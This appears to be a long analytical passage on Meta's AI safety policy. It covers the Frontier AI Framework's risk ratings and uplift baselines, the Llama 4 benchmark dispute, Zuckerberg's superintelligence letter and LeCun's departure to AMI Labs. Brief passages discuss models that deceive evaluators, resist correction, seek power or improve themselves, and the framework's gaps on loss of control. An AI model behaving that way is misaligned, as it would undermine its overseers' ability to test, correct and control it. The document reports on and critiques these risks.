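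For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe an essential part of what an attacker would have to do. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. Meta then listed enabling capabilities, the things a model would have to do well for a scenario to work. Its examples for the laboratory scenario are reproducing a complete protocol and interpreting scientific data such as images.

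Testing starts with these capabilities. If an early version of the model performs poorly on them, Meta continues training and monitors how the capabilities develop, using a "reference class" of comparable models as a guide. If the model performs well, Meta tests whether it would make the whole scenario possible. It may also run an uplift study, as it did for Llama 3. A leadership team then reviews the remaining risk and either approves release or asks for more tests or safeguards. The result is one of three ratings.

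| Rating | Condition | Measure | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model provides significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any | Do not release | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release plan |

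There is no rating below moderate, so a harmless model gets that one too.

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is "an essential controlling factor", meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. "Significant uplift" is a lower threshold, which a model meets if it makes people significantly better at key tasks on the way to a catastrophe, even if they still cannot complete the scenario. Meta gave no number for "significantly" because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one. Senior managers make the final judgement.

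"Stop development" is also not necessarily final. A scenario covers only some of the steps to a catastrophe, so an attacker who completes it may still face other obstacles. When a model reaches the critical level, Meta pauses and looks for such obstacles. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and rates the model again, possibly as high rather than critical, in which case development could resume. The logic is sound, since a weapon is not a threat if nobody can deliver it. But Meta would be revising its rules just after a model had broken them, when it had the most reason to find another obstacle.

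### How a rival can lower the rating

Suppose Meta has trained a new model and wants to know whether it helps with the laboratory scenario. The company recruits novices and asks them to carry out a harmless protocol that resembles a dangerous one. The success rate is 10% among novices who have only textbooks and the internet, and 40% among those who also have the model.

uplift = success with the new model − success with existing resources = 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points

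If Meta's managers treat anything above 15 points as significant, the model gives significant uplift but does not enable the scenario, which requires novices to succeed consistently. Its risk rating is therefore high, and Meta cannot release it under the framework until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

Which safeguards would work depends on how Meta plans to release a model. Meta's examples of safeguards are fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking by country and staged release. Fine-tuned refusals and a filter might be enough for a model inside WhatsApp, but they would not be enough once Meta published the weights. So Meta could properly rate the same model moderate risk as a product and high risk as a download. Applying the framework strictly would push Meta towards closed release for its more dangerous models.

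Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If another company has already published an equally capable model, the control group can use it.

| What the control group has | Control group's success | Success with Meta's model | Uplift | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and the internet | 10% | 40% | 30 points | High |
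| The same, plus the rival's model | 40% | 40% | 0 points | Moderate |

Meta is now allowed to release its model, even though the model is as capable as before and the world has become more dangerous. A critical rating would disappear in the same way, because a scenario that the rival's model also makes possible does not depend on "this particular model". Meta may not even have to run the tests, because the framework's introduction covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its glossary counts only models that exceed them.

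This baseline is looser than the one Meta had used for Llama 3, which was the internet without a language model.

A reasonable defence of the change is that a release decision should depend on how much harm the release adds. If anyone can already download the rival's model, Meta denies a would-be poisoner nothing by withholding its own, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits.

That defence works best when the rival's model is also open. If the rival runs its model on its own servers, refuses dangerous questions and bans people who persist, the model may add little to what a novice can do, and the rival can tighten the safeguards later. Meta's weights would permanently give novices the same capability without those safeguards. The phrase "existing AI models" does not distinguish between open and closed models.

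Small increases can also add up. Suppose three companies release models in turn, raising the novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, then 30%, then 40%. Each increase is 10 points, below the 15-point limit, so every company can honestly report no significant uplift, even though together they have quadrupled the success rate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

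### Lines that are hard to place

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, promptly asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model could do the same, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon. Under Meta's definition, it seems the model would not in either case.

The group also objected that a model had to show all the enabling capabilities before Meta would treat it as having crossed a threshold. The objection is right about the first round of tests, where Meta may stop testing a model that lacks one capability, even though the user or a second model could supply it. It is less fair to the framework as a whole, because the high rating depends on uplift, and a model can provide uplift by helping with one important step.

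The boundary between high and critical is also unclear, because almost any large saving could be either, depending on which attacker's budget Meta has in mind. An outcome counts as net new if attackers cannot achieve it today for a given cost, and some of the cyber scenarios specify a low cost. If a model reduces the cost of a break-in from $200,000 in expert labour to $50,000, a gang with $60,000 can now afford it, so the model uniquely enables the crime at that budget. A gang with $300,000 could already afford the break-in, so for them the model only provides uplift.

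Meta can also avoid a critical rating by changing its plans. The rating applies only if the company cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so it could propose a narrower deployment, with fewer users or heavier filters, and continue development. That may be a sensible response to a dangerous model, but it means the framework is much more likely to keep weights private than to stop Meta from developing a model.

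Finally, the cyber thresholds are high. A model has to be able to break into a company that has installed every update and has strong login protection. A model that could automatically break into badly maintained hospitals would do a lot of damage without reaching those thresholds.

### Misuse without loss of control

All six outcomes involve a human attacker. Meta defined threat modelling as working out how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI", so its method did not cover a system that causes harm against the wishes of the people running it. The framework mentions deception by models only as something that could spoil a test result, and AI that automates AI research only as a way to make a model more capable.

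METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies of Meta and eleven other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the eleven went further than Meta by covering automated AI research, autonomous operation, deceptive models or loss of control. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on urgent risks rather than "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta published criteria for including a risk without explaining why the risks it left out did not meet them. Loss of control would presumably be catastrophic and hard to undo, so the criterion it most likely failed was the need for a scenario that Meta could simulate, but that is a guess. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, according to the change log of the policy's second version, the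 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

The first version therefore did not contradict LeCun's controllability thesis. He could have accepted every threshold in it and still believed that engineers will build machines that obey. The framework fits less well with his confidence that good people's AI will contain bad people's AI. A high rating means Meta should withhold a model from everyone, including defenders, because it expects attackers to gain too much.

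Patel's question about a model that lies to its developers also remained unanswered. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta had ignored catastrophic risks from AI agents in a year when experts expected agents to become a major trend. But it called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession".

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism of five companies' frameworks, including Meta's. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, and argue that the frameworks cover the mines the companies can detect but make almost no allowance for those they cannot. They also object that companies treat test results as the most a model can do, when a test shows only the least, since later users may get more out of it. They believe that artificial superintelligence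 would most likely end in disaster, but their point about tests does not depend on that belief. The point matters especially for open-weight models, which outsiders can keep improving after release.

### What the framework was worth

Meta's framework finally named a condition for withholding a model. Such a condition matters more for a company that publishes weights, because it cannot recall a dangerous model after release. Of the twelve companies whose policies METR reviewed, Meta was one of only six with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

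Starting from outcomes also has advantages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, argues in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that testing how much a model helps someone complete a defined scenario links the model to the eventual harm. A high score in a biology exam alone does not establish that link. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for modelling how risks turn into harm, the highest mark among the twelve companies.

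They gave Meta's framework 21% overall, against a median of 18%. It ranked fourth, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, whose framework their own organisation had helped to write. Its lowest score was 15%, for governance. They used 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and scored what companies promised, without judging whether the promised tests were any good or whether anyone carried them out.

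In February 2025 no American law required Meta to follow its own framework, as the Center for AI Policy complained. California has since passed one, SB-53, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A violation could be hard to prove when the test is whether senior managers considered some uplift "significant".

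Meta applied the framework to at least one open model, Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model for writing and reasoning about computer code. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports a moderate rating, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the tests. Meta compared Code World Model with three other open models: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Given ten attempts at each of 40 professional hacking puzzles, Code World Model solved 10, while the others solved between 7 and 11. In a more realistic test with ten practice machines, none of the four models took over any machine.

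The biology results show what the choice of baseline does. These are the percentages of correct answers on three tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | The three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.0 | 23.8 | 25.7 to 40.7 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | 31.2 | 33.2 to 48.1 |
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 32.7 | 38.5 to 47.4 |

Code World Model did about as well as the experts on virology questions and worse than every rival. Its expert-level answers might have called for an uplift study if the baseline had been a novice with a textbook. But Meta compared the model with those people could already download. By that standard no further study was needed, and Meta concluded that release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk. An uplift study might well have found nothing alarming, since multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of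 laboratory skill. Because Meta compared the model only with open rivals, the objection about closed models doesn't apply to its use of the baseline here.

More seriously, Meta did not test whether fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals or strengthen its dangerous skills, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. Such fine-tuning is the obvious thing to try on a model whose weights anyone can download, and Meta acknowledged that a fuller assessment would include it.

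Meta also looked for signs that the model resisted correction or sought power, behaviors that could make it harder to control. It reported finding nothing concerning, but left out the results because it thought the research was too immature to interpret. The results would not have affected the rating, because the framework had no category for them.

Meta has given no public sign that it ever withheld a Llama model because of a high or critical rating. The nearest candidate is Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its series. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, as of August 2025, Meta had delayed its release, but nothing Meta has published connects the delay to the framework. This silence is only weak evidence that no model was withheld over its rating, because the first version of the framework did not require Meta to publish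 its ratings. Meta could have kept a model that failed inside the company without outsiders learning why.

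## Llama 4 and the superintelligence letter of July 2025

When Meta reported its quarterly results in January 2025, Zuckerberg said that the company had wanted Llama 3 to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). Llama 4 disappointed, Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organisation, and newspapers reported that its new leaders were discussing a closed model. Two weeks after those reports, in his July letter on superintelligence, he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened and gave safety as a reason.

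### A leaderboard score for a different model

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. All three use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into parallel parts ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but the computer must still hold all 400 billion parameters in memory.

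| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 | 109 | Weights public; runs on one chip when compressed |
| Maverick | 17 | 400 | Weights public; runs on one machine |
| Behemoth | 288 | Nearly 2,000 | Still in training |

Meta trained the smaller models partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs, a method known as distillation. Meta reported that Behemoth beat three closed models, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, on several science and mathematics tests. But *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that an early version trailed OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the last of which anyone could already download. Meta claimed the lead only among models that do not reason at length before they answer.

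In the Llama 4 launch post, Meta again said openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. It described its safety measures, which included filtering the training data and running automated attacks that imitate a moderately skilled adversary. Meta did not give a risk rating under its Frontier AI Framework, which was then two months old.

The benchmark dispute began on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, where a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which placed second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one for download.

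LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, adding the downloadable Maverick to its ranking and changing its rules. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The unmodified Maverick then ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin. Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions, and a Meta executive denied any manipulation. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental".

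LeCun was more critical as he left Meta, telling the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which goes beyond the LMArena case. LMArena's statement and Meta's own label establish that case, but the wider charge rests on LeCun's word. He was chief AI scientist at the time and could well have known, but he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to build something he thinks will replace them.

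Outsiders could measure the gap because Meta had published the weights, which let LMArena run the released version of Maverick. Nobody could have done that with a closed model. The episode is also a warning about safety tests, which Meta mostly runs itself, because a risk rating for one version of a model is of little use if the company then releases another.

### Behemoth slips and Meta starts again

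Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had postponed the release from June to autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) summarises the Journal's report, which said that senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Mezha, citing the New York Times, wrote that by July Meta had finished training Behemoth but was still holding it back because of its performance. Notebookcheck later reported that Meta had abandoned the model after disappointing tests. These reports make it less likely that the Frontier AI Framework played a part in the delay, because a model that barely improves on its predecessors is unlikely to receive a high rating under it.

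Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work twice in five weeks. In late May the company split it into a products team and a model-building unit, leaving FAIR separate, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported. In June Meta paid more than $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*, and Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of it.

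On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was putting all of Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. LeCun now reported to Wang (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies keep their best models closed, which may have made a closed model seem more normal inside the new lab.

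Eli Tan reported in the New York Times that within two weeks, Wang and a small group of senior colleagues at the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. His sources, two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, described a discussion, not a decision. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, notes that The Information had a similar story and suspects that the leaks may have come from people who wanted to keep Meta's models open.

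Meta answered that its position on open source was "unchanged". A spokesperson said the company would keep releasing leading open models, had never released everything it developed, and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". Siegler, a technology writer, found this absurd, although he thought a closed model might be the right choice. He thought openness had not made Llama the industry standard, and that DeepSeek may have distilled Llama into something better. Meta's statement is accurate but omits that the company had opened its flagship language models since Llama 2, and that Wang's group was discussing whether to close the next one.

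### What the letter commits Meta to

Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, the day the company announced its second-quarter results. Most of the letter is about giving everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals, and only one sentence concerns open source. Zuckerberg says the benefits of superintelligence should be shared with the world as broadly as possible. He then warns that it "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta must therefore work hard to reduce the dangers and be "careful about what we choose to open source". Still, he says a free society requires empowering people as much as possible.

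This is a weak promise, because it commits Meta only to think about safety before it opens a superintelligent system and to try to reduce the risks. Zuckerberg names no model, capability or test that would rule out a release, and he does not mention the framework that Meta had published for this purpose six months earlier. By writing "choose", he leaves every decision with the company. The phrase also suggests that Meta will keep opening some things, but he does not say whether they will include its best model.

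The warning is also about superintelligence, which Zuckerberg defined for investors that day as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Meta had no such AI, so on a strict reading the letter gives no safety reason for withholding the weights of Behemoth or the model that would replace it.

SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) said that Zuckerberg "will keep superintelligence under proprietary wraps", but he never wrote that. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) said more cautiously that Meta could play down its open-source strategy.

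Meta also made a subtler change to what it proposed to share. In his essay of July 2024, Zuckerberg had argued that open source would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. In the letter he still objects to central control, which he says others in the industry, unlike Meta, want to use to direct superintelligence towards automating all valuable work. But his remedy is now a personal assistant, used through devices such as Meta's glasses, which Meta would deliver "to billions of people across our products". Meta can do this without publishing any weights. If it did, users could direct the assistant only within limits that Meta sets and can change. Zuckerberg had complained about this kind of dependence on another company a year earlier.

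### The danger he does not name

Zuckerberg does not mention loss of control in the letter. He comes closest in the opening lines, where he reports "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and calls the improvement slow but undeniable. People who worry about losing control of AI often start from self-improvement, because a system that keeps making itself more capable may outpace people's ability to check it. Zuckerberg presents it as good news. On the call with investors, he called self-improvement a very important area of research, arguing that a system cannot become smarter than people by learning only from them. The closest he came to an example was that teams at Meta had used Llama 4 to build agents that help improve Facebook's algorithm, in low volume so far.

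Zuckerberg also assumes that people will control superintelligence. "It is an open question what we will direct superintelligence towards," he writes, but he does not discuss whether anyone will be able to direct it. Nolan lists among the letter's risks that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". That phrase comes later in the letter, where Zuckerberg contrasts two uses of the technology and worries about what its owners will want from it.

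"Novel safety concerns" might still include loss of control. The Frontier AI Framework already covered weapons and hacking, so a new concern would have to be something else, or one of those dangers on a much larger scale. Zuckerberg's remedy, being careful about open source, fits misuse better. A system that would not obey Meta would be dangerous on Meta's own servers too, so that caution would come too late. It would still help somewhat, because a company has a better chance of shutting down one copy than a million. But someone whose main fear was loss of control would presumably have written about being careful what to build, and Zuckerberg ended the letter by promising to build superintelligence.

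### What Zuckerberg told investors

That afternoon Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed now that he was pursuing superintelligence and seeking greater returns on his data centres. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg replied, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and that he expected it to remain a leader in open source without opening everything.

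He then gave reasons that are not in the letter. He said some models were getting so big that few others could use them, and that Meta would have to consider whether sharing such a model was useful or "really just primarily helping competitors".

Behemoth's size does limit who can run it. Its two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 4,000 gigabytes. The chips that Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone would fill 50 of them. Llama 3.1 405B needed 16 such chips at the same precision. Still, a university or a start-up can rent 50 chips, and cloud companies could run the model for customers who cannot. Outsiders with the weights could also use Behemoth to train smaller models, as Meta did. So size narrows the group that benefits directly from a release and leaves a larger share of the benefit with well-equipped rivals.

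Zuckerberg's thinking about whether open models help competitors had changed more than he admitted. In 2024 he had written that rivals would gain little from Llama because they already had comparable models. That argument should have become stronger after Llama 4 fell behind, since OpenAI had no need for Llama 4 Maverick. The worry about helping competitors makes sense if he was thinking of a future model that would be ahead of theirs, and he did tell investors that Meta was working on models to "push the frontier in the next year or so". He may also have had weaker rivals in mind, such as companies that build on others' open models.

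He raised safety last, saying that as one approaches "real superintelligence", there is "a whole different set of safety concerns" that Meta needs to take very seriously. His wording implies that the commercial concerns, size and competition, could justify keeping a model private immediately, while the safety concerns applied to systems that did not yet exist.

When reporters asked about the letter, a spokesperson repeated almost word for word the statement Meta had issued two weeks earlier, which appears in *Meta may close future models over superintelligence risks* (Gülen, 2025). Meta's official position on a "mix of open and closed models" therefore predates the letter and does not mention safety.

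### How good the evidence is for each reason

| Reason for holding models back | Who gave it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence brings new dangers | Zuckerberg, in the letter and on the call | His word; he cited no test and no model |
| Some models are too big for most users | Zuckerberg, on the call | Behemoth's published size |
| Releases would help competitors | Zuckerberg, on the call | His word; in 2024 he had argued the opposite |
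| Behemoth was not good enough | Unnamed insiders | Reports in two newspapers, two months apart; Maverick's poor ranking |
| Meta wants a model it can sell | Unnamed insiders | One report, from December 2025 |

Zuckerberg's words on the call with investors carry somewhat more weight than his letter because executives who mislead investors risk a lawsuit, although the call opened with the usual warning that forecasts may prove wrong. He also had little to gain by telling investors, developers and rivals that he might withhold a model for competitive reasons. His warning about safety may have been sincere, but such a warning also flatters a company that wants people to believe it is close to superintelligence.

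Behemoth's weakness is the best supported of the reasons that came from inside Meta. LeCun adds, on the record, that after the benchmark affair Zuckerberg was very upset, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The reorganisation is consistent with his account. But poor performance explains only why Meta did not ship Behemoth, not why the next model should be closed, since a company can replace a weak open model with a strong open one.

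Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that a model codenamed Avocado might be closed so that Meta could tightly control who used it and sell access. Selling access would invalidate the 2024 essay's argument that openness cost Meta no revenue. In July, however, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, was still telling investors that generative AI would not bring in meaningful revenue that year or the next. The plan to charge for a model may have come after the first talk of closing one, or Li may have expected sales to take time to produce meaningful revenue.

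No insider in these accounts mentions a failed safety test or a fear of losing control of a model. This is only weak evidence that Meta had no such concerns, because people who leak to business reporters tend to discuss commercial matters.

### An old reservation in a new place

Zuckerberg had already expressed such caution in the conditions he set in podcasts. When he announced in January 2024 that Meta was aiming for general intelligence, he also promised to "open source it responsibly" (quoted by GZERO Media).

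Zuckerberg now thought the condition was closer to applying. In 2024 he had told Patel that he did not think a runaway improvement in AI was particularly likely, but in the letter he wrote that Meta's systems were beginning to improve themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. He had previously voiced the reservation on podcasts, and now he included it in a manifesto of his own. Developers who had built on Llama because of the 2024 essay had reason to take notice, though they could not tell from the letter what to expect. Meta kept its next flagship closed, then announced plans in August 2026 to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026), and the letter is compatible with both decisions.

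## LeCun's departure and his world-model company

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published its framework and when Zuckerberg wrote the letter on superintelligence. He left five months after the letter. He attributes his departure to something other than Meta's retreat from open weights, although it looks like part of that retreat, perhaps even its cause, because he had pushed so hard for an open Llama 2.

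### Why he left

Before the reorganisation of June 2025, LeCun reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) connects his move to Wang's organisation with Zuckerberg's turn towards language-model products that Meta could ship quickly. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs. *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to quit, plans AMI startup* (Tech World BD, 2025) reports that the cuts affected FAIR, the lab LeCun had founded. The Chinese technology site DoNews listed Tian Yuandong, a leading researcher, among the losses, and reported that LeCun was distancing himself from Llama.

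On 19 November LeCun announced on Facebook that he would leave at the end of the year. In the post, quoted by Channels TV (2025), he wrote that he was starting a company "to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" he had pursued with colleagues for several years. exchange4media's *Yann LeCun to Exit Meta After 12-Year Tenure* reports that Meta would be a partner, although only some of the uses he foresaw fitted its business. A person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the two sides had not settled the terms as of that day (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

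A few weeks later, LeCun was much less polite about Meta, even though it was going to partner with his new company. Over lunch in Paris, in a Financial Times interview that Heikkilä wrote up as *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, he said that staying had become politically difficult. Zuckerberg liked his work on world models, but the people hired for the superintelligence push were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they believed in large language models and little else. He suspected that many at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop telling the world that such models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His research was also proving useful for jet engines and heavy industry, which did not interest Meta.

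He also had an older grievance. He said his side had offered Meta's generative AI group plenty of new ideas, but the group kept choosing things that were "essentially safe and proved", where "safe" meant conventional.

LeCun mentions openness twice in the interview, both times when describing past events. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun set three conditions: he would keep his post at New York University, he would not move to California, and the new lab would make its results public. Later he insisted on an open Llama. He does not say that Meta's growing caution about open weights drove him out. He would probably have complained about closed models if they had mattered much to his decision, since he was candid enough in the same interview to call his manager inexperienced and say that Meta had fudged its benchmark results. He also had little reason yet to resign over the issue,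 because Meta had not shipped a closed flagship model. It had only published a cautious letter, and people had leaked some internal discussions.

LeCun explained his departure by saying that language models would not get Meta to superintelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still giving this explanation at the RAISE conference in July 2026. Safety could have been a reason in principle, since he considers language models intrinsically unsafe and Meta was about to spend enormous sums on them, but it was not his objection.

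### Did Meta change because he lost influence?

| Date | Meta | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Publishes the Frontier AI Framework | Chief AI scientist, reporting to Cox |
| 30 June 2025 | Forms Meta Superintelligence Labs | Begins reporting to Wang |
| Mid-July 2025 | Wang's group reportedly discusses a closed model | Still chief AI scientist |
| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg publishes the superintelligence letter | Still chief AI scientist |
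| October 2025 | Cuts about 600 AI jobs | Distances himself from Llama |
| 19 November 2025 | Agrees to be a partner in his company | Announces his departure |
| December 2025 | Reportedly considers closing its next model, Avocado | Raises money and leaves |

The timing of Meta's framework does not fit the reading that Meta retreated from openness once LeCun, the main advocate of openness, lost influence with Zuckerberg. Meta wrote down its conditions for withholding a model about five months before LeCun got a new manager, and it had promised to do so in May 2024. Zuckerberg had voiced similar reservations on podcasts in 2023 and 2024, while LeCun's argument for Llama was winning.

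The letter fits better, since it came a month after the reorganisation. But LeCun's place on the organisation chart is a poor measure of his influence. He had not run FAIR since about 2018 and had little hand in Meta's language models. He could influence releases only by persuading Zuckerberg, who both approved the open Llama 2 and wrote the letter. The bigger change in the summer of 2025 was that Zuckerberg was also being advised by Wang and by researchers from three companies that keep their best models closed. If changes in personnel explain Meta's shift, these arrivals probably explain more of it than LeCun's departure does. Even this explanation does not easily account for August 2026, when Meta announced plans to open the weights of a leading model again, eight months after LeCun, its best-known advocate of openness, had left.

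The other reading is that LeCun left over the direction of research and that openness was incidental. Most of the evidence for this is his own word, and a founder raising a billion dollars has a strong incentive to describe his exit as a bet on better technology. But his later actions are consistent with his account, since he took the programme and its name with him. In the Paris talk transcribed by Language Log, which he gave while working for Meta, he already called the goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence" and explained that his team pronounced AMI like the French word for friend.

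"Incidental" may be slightly too strong. Publication was a condition of LeCun's taking the job, and he might well have left sooner if Meta had broken it. But Meta was still publishing FAIR's research in 2025, including the weights of Code World Model. The larger problem with this reading is that it explains why LeCun left but not why Meta became more cautious. Even if it is correct, Meta's caution could have come from the new arrivals, the money or the fear of misuse.

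### A billion dollars for a different kind of model

The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence or AMI Labs, is based in Paris. In December 2025, before it had launched, it was trying to raise €500 million, DoNews reported. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company, then less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, about twice that target, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, and The Sociable also lists Toyota's venture fund and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company.

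LeCun is AMI's executive chairman. He told Heikkilä that he was too disorganised and too old to be chief executive. That job went to Alexandre LeBrun, who had sold an earlier company, Wit.ai, to Facebook and then ran Nabla, a medical AI company. At Nabla, according to The Sociable, he saw first-hand what can go wrong when a language model invents facts in a clinic. Saining Xie is chief science officer and Michael Rabbat leads the work on world models. AMI also planned offices in Montreal, Singapore and New York, where LeCun still teaches, according to celebsover50's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI That Understands the Physical World*.

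AMI Labs says on its website that it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". The argument for a new kind of model starts with the first aim. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can assign each one a probability of coming next. A camera produces millions of continuous values per second, most of them impossible to forecast. LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that a generative model is bound to fail if it has to forecast everything. A reader quoted the passage in a forum thread that rbanffy (2026) opened under the interview's title, *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models*.

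Suppose a camera watches a forklift approach a junction in a warehouse, where it turns left half the time and right half the time. Call the left turn −1 and the right turn +1. A model that must make a single prediction, and whose error is the square of the distance from the truth, does best by predicting 0. Its error is then always 1, whereas a guess of +1 has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. But 0 is the wall between the two aisles, where the forklift never goes. In a predicted video the result is a blur. (Newer video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future instead of averaging them, though they still have to paint every detail of the floor.)

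LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns what the camera sees into a short summary, and a predictor P tries to forecast the later summary from the earlier one. When x is the scene now, a is an action and y is the scene afterwards, training tries to reduce

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The model's prediction is compared with a summary of y, whereas a generative model's prediction would be compared with y itself. The encoder can therefore leave out the scuff marks on the floor, and the model is not penalized for failing to predict them. The encoder cannot leave out the forklift's turn, because a planner needs that information. In his 2022 paper, LeCun handles such cases with an extra variable that can take different values for different possible futures.

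The formula also has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every scene the same summary, so the error is zero but the model learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA goes into preventing it. In late May 2026, researchers close to LeCun posted new theory about the target such models should learn but also showed that current models remain brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). At a machine-learning conference that July, AMI's Pascale Fung argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, as 雷峰网 reports in *AMI Labs 冯雁*.

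On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study which they say shows that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, treats it as possible proof that a model's size does not determine its quality. For scale, a model 660 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B would have about 0.6 billion parameters and fit on a phone. If small world models turn out to be that good, the engineering case for LeCun's programme will look much stronger. Releasing them openly would also be a bigger decision, since far more people could run them than could run the largest Llama.

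### What the summary leaves out

Reports of this work describe how well a model represents the world, and none of the work is about guardrails. A planner needs a good representation before any guardrail can function, but the representation doesn't specify what the planner should avoid.

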